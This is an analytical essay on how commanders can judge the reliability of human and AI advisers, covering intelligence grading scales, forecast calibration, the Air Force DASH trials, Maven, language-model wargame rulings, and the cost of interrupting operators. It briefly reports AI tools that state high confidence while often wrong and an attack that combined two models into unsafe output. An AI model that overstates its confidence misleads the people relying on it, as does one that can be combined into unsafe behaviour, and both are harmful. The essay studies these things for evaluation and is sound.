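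Samet found that 10 of his 37 captains treated the letter and the number as independent, as the manual required, while the other 27 assumed that a good letter went with a good number. In an earlier task, the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. One report pointed to each camp, and they had to choose between the reports using only their grades, for instance A3 against C1. They chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time, and 78 percent when they repeated the test two weeks later. Two steps down in the letter lowered their probability estimates about as much as one step down in the number. More recently, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated codes without a story attached. They gave the letter and the number about equal weight in most comparisons when judging accuracy, but leaned towards the letter when judging trustworthiness. The weight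 people give a source's record seems to depend partly on the wording of the question.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed widely on what percentage each one meant. Their figures for a C source ran from 40 to 80 percent, and for a D source from 15 to 70. A commander who would act at 50 percent could therefore act on a C source or hold off, depending on which captain explained the grade. The real spread may well be wider, because Samet dropped 12 of his 49 subjects for incoherent answers.

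More than 80 percent of the captains blamed the system's problems on officers who couldn't use it properly, but Samet blamed the scales. His results support this, since each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, which careless people would not have been. The words meant different things to different captains. Samet proposed replacing the pair of ratings with a single number for the chance that a report is true, while the staff kept a running record of each source, perhaps with separate figures for different kinds of information. A single number is closer to what a commander needs, but the staff must still keep the source's record, or nobody could work out afterwards whether the informant or the analyst had been wrong.

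### "A fair chance of success"

Forecasts expressed in words can be misread. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and thought it had about a 30 percent chance of success. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Gray later believed that his wording had enabled a strategic blunder, and Kennedy resented that his military advisers hadn't expressed their doubts more clearly.

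Officials knew that intelligence agencies conveyed uncertainty poorly long before they did much about it. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who headed a White House intelligence committee, told the heads of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that current methods were "unsatisfactory", according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, a CIA history. He sent them a RAND paper on alternatives, most of them numerical.

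American intelligence agencies now share a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. This is an improvement on "a fair chance", but a commander who will act only at 70 percent or above still can't tell from "likely" whether to act. The definitions also vary between countries. A Canadian intelligence unit whose forecasts researchers have studied in detail used "almost certain" for 9 chances in 10. Its "almost certain" therefore allowed for an error one time in ten, compared with at most one in twenty under the American standard, a difference that matters to a coalition staff reading both countries' reports.

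Turning vague words back into numbers afterwards is difficult. American researchers once compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which analysts trade on whether events will happen. They had analysts read the reports and estimate the probability that each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a critical reply, points out that these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The readers had probably read some of their own opinions into the reports, as Kennedy did.

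### How often analysts are right

The Canadian unit recorded its forecasts as numbers, so they could be scored against later events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected the forecasts that 15 analysts on the Middle East and Africa made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had one of nine values, from 0/10 to 10/10. Experts from outside the division determined what had happened. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were left out because their wording was too vague, or events too mixed, for a clear verdict. After some smaller exclusions, 1,514 remained.

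The analysts did very well, with about 94 percent of their forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Their mean squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.074. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Mandel and Barnes had left out the roughly 16 percent of forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" and had no number. To check whether this made the analysts look better than they were, they counted those forecasts as 50 percent, which raised the score only to 0.097.

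Calibration was also good, with stated probabilities typically 12.7 percentage points away from actual frequencies. Most of that gap came from the analysts' underconfidence. The correction that worked best on the unit's own scale turned a forecast of 75 percent into 90 and one of 25 percent into 10, which shrank the gap to 4.6 points. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, and they warn other organisations against copying it. The correction also turned 90 percent into 100, which does little harm to an average but would be dangerous where the threshold for acting is 99.9 percent, because it removes the remaining doubt.

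Underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on important ones. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution among analysts who must defend their judgements to sceptical managers and clients, and they regard it as a lesser fault than overconfidence. It is still a problem for a commander, because an underconfident analyst understates likely threats and overstates unlikely ones. A commander who acts on threats of 20 percent or more would respond to one rated at 25 percent that should have been rated at 10.

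A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, could score 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts, this time by translating verbal probabilities into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. The study found no support for the idea that they did well because their topics were easy.

The Canadian forecasts were much better than those of the political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied earlier. They accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's experts. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Tetlock's experts replied anonymously, while the Canadian forecasts went through managers, colleagues and officials before release. The Canadian score therefore measures the work of an office with time for review, and is little evidence of how well a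 watch officer would judge with four minutes and nobody to ask. The finished reports left out the numbers, so even the unit's own clients never saw them.

There is encouraging evidence that a person's record predicts their later performance. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People forecast better if they were open-minded, knew more about politics, had trained in probabilistic reasoning, or worked in teams that shared information. So it makes sense to grade forecasters in advance, and training can improve them.

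It is hard to get enough forecasts to grade each person. The tournament's participants made about 200 each. The Canadian analysts averaged about 100 each in the scored sample, or 11 for each value on the scale, which is too few to tell whether events that one analyst rates at 75 percent happen 75 or 90 percent of the time.

### Qualified to stand the watch

Watch officers make few forecasts that anyone could score, so forces certify them instead. In the U.S. Navy, a sailor works through a standard list of knowledge and tasks for a particular station, and someone already qualified signs off each item. The sailor also stands the watch under supervision, often faces a board of examiners, and qualifies when the captain or a delegate approves. Under the same system, the captain designates tactical action officers in writing. Before the ship deploys, outside trainers test its watch as a team with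 simulated attacks and breakdowns.

Certification is a good check on whether people know their procedures and can carry them out together, but a poor measure of how often they will be wrong. The result is usually a pass or a fail, so an excellent watch and a barely adequate one can hold the same qualification. There are also too few trials to show that a failure rate is low. By the calculation used earlier for Petrov, a team that handles ten out of ten simulated attacks correctly still has an average estimated failure rate of one in twelve. Lowering that to one in a hundred would take 98 successes in a row, which a computer program can attempt in an afternoon but a crew can't. Even a perfect run over 51 engagements, the number the Carney fought, would leave the estimate just under 2 percent.

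Drills can also teach the wrong base rate, because trainers have only a few days with a ship and fill them with attacks. If 19 of the 20 contacts in a drill are hostile, an officer who calls every contact hostile scores 95 percent and learns a habit that could kill people in a strait full of fishing boats and airliners. But drills give feedback within the hour. On a real watch, an officer who misses a submarine may have the same quiet night as one who correctly ignores a harmless echo, and may never learn of the mistake.

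A test can lose its value once careers depend on it. In 2014 the U.S. Air Force disclosed that dozens of nuclear missile officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. Because of the cheating, a string of perfect scores was not evidence that any particular officer knew the job.

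A captain who has spent six months with a radar operator knows things no certificate shows, such as whether she reports early and corrects herself or waits until she is sure. Some commanders also send trusted observers to gather this kind of knowledge for them. This knowledge is probably the most useful track record a commander has in the moment, and also the least checked. Nobody writes it down, it is lost when the captain leaves, and it gives more weight to memorable calls than to the many routine ones that were right.

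Rank is only a modest guide to whose judgement is better. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the senior Canadian analysts put the higher probability on the one that happened 95 percent of the time, and the juniors 91 percent. If a senior and a junior with those records disagreed, and their errors were independent, the senior would be right about two times in three. That is a reason to lean towards the senior, but not to ignore the junior. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found no benefit from experience, so even this modest advantage may not carry over to other kinds of judgement.

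No such evidence supports grading people on likeability, and an assured manner can mislead. The Canadian analysts were most hesitant on hard and important questions, but their forecasts on those questions were still good. A commander who prefers officers who sound certain would have graded them lower on the questions where their advice mattered most.

### Whether a grade helps when there are only minutes

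A letter and a number may be too coarse to help someone with three minutes to decide. The captains' averages for combined grades ran from 14 percent for E5 to 96 percent for A1, so the grade makes no difference at the extremes discussed in the last section. A captain who should fire on a 0.1 percent chance of a missile should fire even on an E5, and a president who needs 99.9 percent should not launch even on an A1.

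Most decisions are less extreme, such as whether to send a drone to look, wake the captain or move a patrol off a road, and their thresholds might be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. If the threshold for moving the patrol is 50 percent, the captains' averages would justify moving it on a B3 (67 percent) and leaving it in place on a D3 (48 percent), though the D3 is so close to the threshold that a sensible officer would want to know more.

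A grade saves the commander from having to find someone who can answer questions about a source and its report. The blogger pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* that an analyst who sees B2 already knows that the source has a strong record, that the report fits with other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it.

That saving depends on the staff agreeing beforehand on what the grades mean as percentages. They could do this by all grading the same twenty old reports and discussing the differences. Graders also have to use the whole scale. If they mark three-quarters of reports B2, as graders did in the Army's field exercise, the commander will ask the question anyway.

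## Measuring machine advisers against people on the same task

Testers can measure a machine adviser's error rate much more easily than a watch officer's, but the rate means little on its own. A tool that produces a workable plan 60 percent of the time could be a poor adviser or an excellent one, depending on how often the people it helps would produce one without it. The most useful tests therefore give people and machines the same problems.

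### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force ran three tests like this in Las Vegas in 2025, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They brought together software developers and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station. In the first test, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed that the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Practice on the first scenario may have contributed to the improvement, since the battle managers used the software second. Having half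 of them start with the software would have removed that doubt.

The second experiment, that summer, covered only the choice of weapon system to use against an identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley also says the software's accuracy was on a par with people's, but gives no figure. In one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. This is a projection, and a fix chosen after seeing which plans failed may not work on other plans.

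Estimates of the software's speed advantage over people vary widely. Major General Robert Claude said that the tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the advantage at 16 times. The eight seconds exclude the time a person needs to check the plans.

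Checking matters because some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. That error is harder to catch than an absurd plan because the reviewer has to think about the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. His remarks don't contradict the official finding, since software can match people's accuracy and still make many mistakes if the people make many too.

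### Ninety-seven percent against 48

In the third experiment, DASH-3, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

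The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its reliability. If six tools each had a true rate of 90 percent and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the best of the six scores would average about 96 percent by luck alone. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew, but Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

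The problems also didn't suit the people. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said he had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked on an unclassified imitation of their usual systems. They had about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data to read beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of it. An experienced staff working on familiar problems would presumably have done much better than 48 percent. But crews in war regularly face problems they haven't trained for, and forgetting under pressure is a weakness the software doesn't share.

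The best tool also had help from its developers, who had the same 20 pages but standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a crisis, new data would arrive without that preparation. People might also have forgotten less if someone had turned their 20 pages into a well-organised reference card.

The tools' main weakness in DASH-2 was weather, and DASH-3 hardly tested it. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the tools had begun checking for cloud before proposing an infrared weapon.

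Neither Henley nor Ohlund explains who decided that a plan was viable, or by what standard. If the judges knew which plans came from software, their opinions of software could have affected the scores. A viable plan may also be far from the best one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

Drawing up courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

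These weaknesses shrink the advantage but probably don't reverse it, because a gap of 49 points is too wide to explain by luck in picking the winner. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a good tool with carefully prepared data can draft plans for unfamiliar problems better than a hurried crew that has read the same material. It is still unclear how the tool would compare with an expert staff on familiar work.

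The Air Force ran a follow-up in May 2026 and another DASH in July, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the May data was unfinished, but that early trends showed decisions getting significantly faster. Error rates will matter more than speed to a commander deciding whether to trust the tools.

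### Thousands of plans to check

Suppose a tool as accurate as the best one in DASH-3 produced 6,000 plans for 20 problems, as two tools did in DASH-2. That is 300 plans per problem. Three percent, or 180 plans, would be unworkable, and nobody would know which ones without checking. One person spending a minute on each of the 6,000 plans would need 100 hours.

Suppose a reviewer checks the plans, catching 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the good ones. The table gives the results for the two DASH-2 figures and the DASH-3 figure.

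| Workable plans | Unworkable plans in 6,000 | Unworkable plans the reviewer misses | Reviewer's rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 180 | 21% |
| 90% | 600 | 60 | 50% |
| 97% | 180 | 18 | 78% |

A better tool produces fewer bad plans, so fewer get past the reviewer, but a larger share of the reviewer's objections are wrong. As with missile warnings, false alarms make up a larger share of the alarms when real problems are rarer, and it becomes tempting to ignore the reviewer.

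The DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations, and a commander in a hurry would look at the first two or three, not 300 plans for one problem. The most useful score would therefore be how often the top-ranked plan works, but neither of Henley's articles includes it. A tool that produced many bad plans could still be valuable if it always ranked a good one first.

Bad plans probably also cluster on certain problems. Software that ignores cloud may repeatedly propose infrared weapons for the same cloudy target. The 180 bad plans could be spread evenly, nine to a problem, or they could all be for one problem and make up more than half of its 300 plans. In the second case, a commander who distrusts the first plan and takes the next one on the list gains little protection.

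Still, the software did much better than the people on these figures. A commander who picked one plan at random for each of the 20 problems would get, on average, 0.6 unworkable plans from the best tool and about ten from the people in DASH-3.

### Maven's older scores

In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the Maven system. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Military Times repeated these numbers when writing about the Minab strike, but image recognition has changed a great deal since 2024, and they are no guide to how the system performs today.

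These scores also leave out details a commander would want from any newer score. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the hit rate from the false-alarm rate, so a tool that misses tanks and one that labels school buses as tanks can have the same score. There is also no bad-weather figure for human analysts. They too see less through cloud, so the gap between them and the software might have been wider or narrower in bad weather.

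A lower score doesn't always make the software the worse choice. Suppose the two percentages were hit rates, and 100 vehicles appeared in a week of drone footage, but analysts had time to watch only a tenth of it. The analysts would find about 8 vehicles, and the software would find 60 from all the footage. If analysts then checked only what the software had marked, they could remove many of its false alarms, but they would never see the 40 vehicles it missed.

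In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A commander who acted on any advice rated above 50 percent confidence would have followed the tool and been wrong about three times out of four.

Constant miscalibration is easy to correct, since anyone who knows the record can read "90" as "25". But Maven's accuracy dropped in bad weather, so one correction may not be enough. The staff would then need a separate record for each kind of condition and a way to tell which condition they were in.

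### Testing a language model

It is fairly simple to test an image-recognition program by showing it pictures whose contents are known and counting its mistakes. Language models and the people they would advise can take a similar test. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and three small language models the same ten multiple-choice questions about a manual for identifying radars and other electronic equipment. The models could look up passages in the manual and ran on a laptop without an internet connection, as secure intelligence work requires.

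Three analysts answered all ten questions correctly and the fourth answered eight. The main model also answered eight, matching only the lowest human score, although the abstract says it matched the human score. By the calculation used earlier for Petrov, a score of 8 out of 10 gives an average estimated error rate of 25 percent, and a perfect score gives about 8 percent. The analysts were probably better, but ten questions are too few to tell by how much.

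The model took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts averaged 26.5. When Dantas and colleagues also asked for a short justification, which a reviewer would need to check the answers, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. Another model got seven questions right without justifications and five with them. All three models were small and already old by 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models. The time and accuracy lost in producing answers that a person can check will probably remain an issue, though, at least on computers small enough to take into the field.

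An exam like this tests one narrow use, but companies have advertised language models for much more. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe demonstrations of something close to an all-purpose "battle buddy", which would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. A good score on identifying enemy units is weak evidence of how well a model would command the vehicle. They recommend limiting a model to a defined set of tasks, because operators will otherwise use it for jobs that nobody has tested.

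They also warn that performance can decline without the operator noticing. Programs that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. For military tools, this means testing in several sets of conditions and reporting the results separately, as the Pentagon did with Maven's bad-weather figure, because a single average would hide the conditions in which the tool fails.

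Facts that language models make up, which developers call hallucinations, are also harder to spot than a box drawn round the wrong thing on a photograph, so a test has to compare each factual claim with its source. The DASH-3 organisers monitored the tools for hallucinations and observed none. The tools had a defined set of data that people had checked, and telling a model to rely on such data is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. Ohlund remained wary of models that had not been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

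### The same question, asked twice

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much this matters in wargames, where an umpire decides whether each player's action succeeds. A commander might similarly ask a staff officer how likely a proposed action is to work.

Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a computer break-in. For each action, the player had claimed a probability of success, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls and had AI models from Anthropic and Google make the rulings again. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the player needed 9 and had a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's model, which was free to set its own target, required 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

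Running the same model a second time changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when the model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the target itself. Replacing one company's model with the other's raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points over a rerun of the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. So the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. A staff that wants consistent estimates should probably give its model a reference figure and ask it to justify any departure.

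Totals hide most of this variation. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes largely cancelled out. A test that counted only how many plans a model approved would find almost no difference, even though different plans had passed. Some conclusions were also very fragile. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings and became stronger or weaker whenever Epstein reran a model.

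The models gave little indication of which rulings were unreliable. Each model on the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them stated was 56 percent. Rulings on which the four models disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's than the rest. A commander who treats a staff officer's hesitation as a warning may get no such signal from a model.

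The exercise had no correct answers, so Epstein could measure how often a ruling changed but not which ruling was better. No human umpires ruled on the same actions. Human judgments also vary, as the officers' grades of intelligence reports did, so a 15 percent change rate might be better or worse than a human umpire's.

Epstein cites two other wargame studies, by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, both from 2024, that had language models play and compared their choices with those of human experts. Such comparisons can show that a model chooses differently from experts, but without a correct answer they can't show who chose better. The models in these studies are also long out of date. The method is worth repeating with current models, preferably with several runs of each and more than one group of experts.

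### Errors that build up over many steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses what to look up and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 documented testing practices, most of them from American, British and NATO bodies. It found that the practices rested on eight assumptions, such as that a system behaves the same way each time and stays the same after testing. It also found that agents weaken all eight.

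The length of the chain is one reason. Suppose software carried out all 13 steps of the Air Force's planning model, each step was right 97 percent of the time, and any mistake spoiled the plan. If the errors were independent, only 67 percent of plans would be right. For 97 percent of plans to be right, each step would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time. A real chain could do better if later steps caught earlier mistakes, or worse if an early mistake led the software to look in the wrong places. Nobody can tell which by testing the steps one at a time.

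Richard and colleagues use invented scenarios to illustrate several other problems. In one, an agent proposes to reassign two units. Moving a maintenance unit between support areas is harmless, but moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, would leave the force exposed. Conventional testing would put both moves in one category, "unit reassignment", and might test only one.

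In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships at sea. It passes this picture from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own earlier inferences. Its memory grows every day, so after a month it may behave differently from the system the testers approved, although no one has changed any software. Normal procedure calls for new tests only after a declared change, so this change in behavior would not trigger them.

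Combining tested parts creates problems too. One agent might work out supplies, a second the strikes and a third the reconnaissance, and each could be right on its own assumptions about where the forces are. If the assumptions differ, the combined plan fails. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker used two supposedly safe models together and got unsafe output 43 percent of the time, though each model had complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that a combination of safe parts can be unsafe, but because the attack was deliberate, it doesn't measure how often a command system would go wrong by accident.

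One proposed approach is to test narrower claims than "this system is reliable". Testers could approve an agent for one defined role, examine how it reaches an answer as well as the answer, and have other software check high-consequence actions against written rules before they are carried out. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved version, regularly give it the same inputs as the version in service, and retest if the answers diverge. Each approval would have an expiry date and a named owner. These proposals are sensible but largely untested in military command. The criticism of existing methods is also inferred from how agents work and based on public documents, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

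### Reliability or fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, doubts that error rates are the right measure for much of this work. Pfaff accepts them for tools that classify vehicles, because someone can check a label and retrain the model if it is wrong. Plans and predictions are different because nobody can know beforehand whether a plan is right. Even the result may not settle the question, since the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed.

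Pfaff also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. He would judge the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its surroundings. In every decision cycle, the staff would ask whether the system presents relevant information intelligibly, gives plausible explanations, and revises them as events unfold. The arrangement wouldn't have to succeed every time, just as predators don't have to catch everything they chase.

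Suppose one tool's plans are workable 97 percent of the time, but its users have become complacent and catch only a fifth of the bad ones. About 2.4 bad plans in every hundred get through. A second tool's plans are workable only 90 percent of the time, but its users stay alert and catch four-fifths of the bad ones, so 2 in every hundred get through, fewer than with the more reliable tool. The headline figures from DASH-3 compare software alone with people alone. They omit the error rate of people who use the software, which is the figure a commander would most want.

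Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether operators rely on a system too much or too little without a measured baseline for the system. An error rate can serve as that baseline. It also helps in judging how well tools fit the situation, because a staff that feels its tools suit the situation may be right, or may have grown used to them. Without some count of mistakes, the staff would find it hard to notice the fit getting worse.

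Pfaff also classes too much advice as uncheckable. A course of action contains many claims that staff can check before anyone acts on it, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel or whether its weapon works through cloud. Predictions that are debatable individually can still be scored as a group. Nobody could have proved that one of the Canadian analysts was wrong to put a single event at 75 percent, but their forecasts together gave a clear record of accuracy. The same method would work for a model's predictions if staffs recorded them as numbers and later compared them with what happened.

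His argument is strongest for questions with few precedents, such as whether a particular government would treat a blockade as an act of war. There may never be enough similar cases to score any adviser, and some uncertainty would remain however good the adviser was. Probasco and colleagues compare this uncertainty to that of a coin toss, where thousands of earlier tosses don't help anyone call the next one. For such questions, a commander has to judge the reasoning, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

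## What it costs to stop and ask

A commander who can't settle a doubt from a grade or an error rate can ask someone. A captain who is told that a contact is hostile, for example, might ask the radar operator how she knows. An unplanned question like this delays the decision and takes the operator away from her screen while she works out the answer. The captain notices the delay but may never learn that the operator missed another contact during it, because nobody saw that contact to report it.

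### From the question to the resumed task

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into stages. Suppose the operator is following a dozen aircraft when the captain calls her on the headset. The call is the alert. The interruption lag is the few seconds before she turns to the question, when she can finish typing a label or memorize what she meant to do next. She then works out the answer and gives it. When she looks back at the screen, she needs time to remember or work out where she was before she can resume the task, and this time is called the resumption lag. The aircraft have also moved while she was talking, so she has to find changes she didn't see happen.

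People who are interrupted sometimes never go back to the task. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in 1987 that air traffic control contacted in the middle of a checklist. The crew forgot to finish it, tried to take off with the flaps wrongly set and crashed, and 154 people on board died. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) adds that the controller's message also misled the pilots, because it warned of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they mistook their flap problem for it.

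Trafton and colleagues tested whether warning people of an interruption helps them resume their task afterward. They had 17 staff of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory plan tank missions on a computer, choosing tanks, fuel and ammunition to attack three targets. The screen switched for about 30 seconds to a different job, classifying aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral, ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions. Eight people were warned eight seconds before each switch, and their keyboard and mouse froze until it came. The other nine got no warning.

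The participants talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could hear when they prepared for an interruption. Those who got a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, and those who didn't prepared for 3.1. Most of the preparation concerned the next step, such as cutting a tank's load of munitions, rather than what the person had just done. In the first session the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds. By the second session the unwarned group had improved so much that the difference was no longer statistically significant.

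Stopping work for eight seconds to save four loses time overall, but Trafton and colleagues suspect that one or two seconds would work as well. A captain could provide that much by saying "Radar, question for you" and pausing before asking it. The effect of practice also suggests that a watch team that answers questions every day should get better at resuming its work afterward.

However, the tank plan did not change during the interruptions, whereas an air picture keeps changing. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), 110 people tried to track five of twelve moving dots, which kept moving out of sight while the people did arithmetic for 5, 15 or 30 seconds. People with better working memory found the right dots more accurately after interruptions of every length. After 15 or 30 seconds, but not after five, people who were good at visual search also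 resumed faster, which suggests that they were rebuilding the picture by looking. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, a study of simulated air traffic control, likewise found that rehearsal was not an important part of recovery. A warning may still help, because Scientifique en chef du Québec's *Solutions for effective task resumption* describes research in which one helped with tasks that keep changing. An operator can probably answer a yes-or-no question from memory and carry on, but a question that takes half a minute forces her to rebuild the picture.

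*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) measured how long people take to notice changes that happened while they were interrupted. Thirty-five members of the public watched a simulated naval air picture with about 50 aircraft and reported important changes, such as a sudden descent or a turn towards the ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes. People took 34 percent longer to report changes that had happened during a blank than changes that had happened in view, not counting the blank itself. On a plain display the averages were 23 and 17 seconds. Trained operators would presumably be quicker, but even a few seconds' delay is serious for a crew under missile attack, like the Carney's.

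### Operators who answered the chat first

Cummings studied what happens when operators must divide their attention between weapons and questions. She had 42 Navy participants control simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. Their main job was to monitor the missiles and retarget them when the situation changed. Meanwhile, a chat box on the same display showed them questions from a supervisor, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed or which missile could reach a certain target soonest.

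Cummings had expected the questions to be unobtrusive, and had included them to measure how busy and how well informed the operators were. She told the participants repeatedly that retargeting came first and chat came last. Many still answered every waiting question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. She labelled people "chatty" if they were still answering a question ten seconds after an alert to retarget, and found that they scored lower overall on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores.

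That link is modest, and it doesn't prove that chat caused the poor scores. People who were struggling with the missiles may have turned to questions they knew how to answer. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she hadn't planned it. The behaviour itself is harder to dismiss, since the participants ignored clear instructions. On a real ship, where the question might come from the captain, operators would probably be more tempted to answer at once. Telling them to answer when they are free is therefore not enough, and the person asking has to hold the question back.

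Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that chat was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the military said managing it was sometimes a "nightmare". They also cite Gopher and colleagues, who found that people lose time merely by considering whether to switch tasks. A message marked "no hurry" therefore still takes the operator's time, because the operator has to read it to find out that it can wait.

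### Choosing the moment

McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions. His 36 volunteers played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. From time to time they also had to match coloured shapes, in a task that covered the game while it kept running. McFarlane designed the tasks to resemble the work of an identification supervisor on a warship with the Aegis air-defence system, who keeps the tracks of many aircraft up to date while leaders interrupt with requests for information.

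With immediate interruption, the shapes appeared as soon as they were due. With negotiated interruption, a flash announced them and the player chose when to deal with them. With mediated interruption, the computer held them back until few diplomats were in the air, much as a watch supervisor might hold a captain's question until the operator has a quiet moment. With scheduled interruption, any waiting shapes appeared together every 25 seconds.

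| Aim | Best timing | Worst timing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main task | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Prompt answers | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Accurate answers | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| No request left undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |

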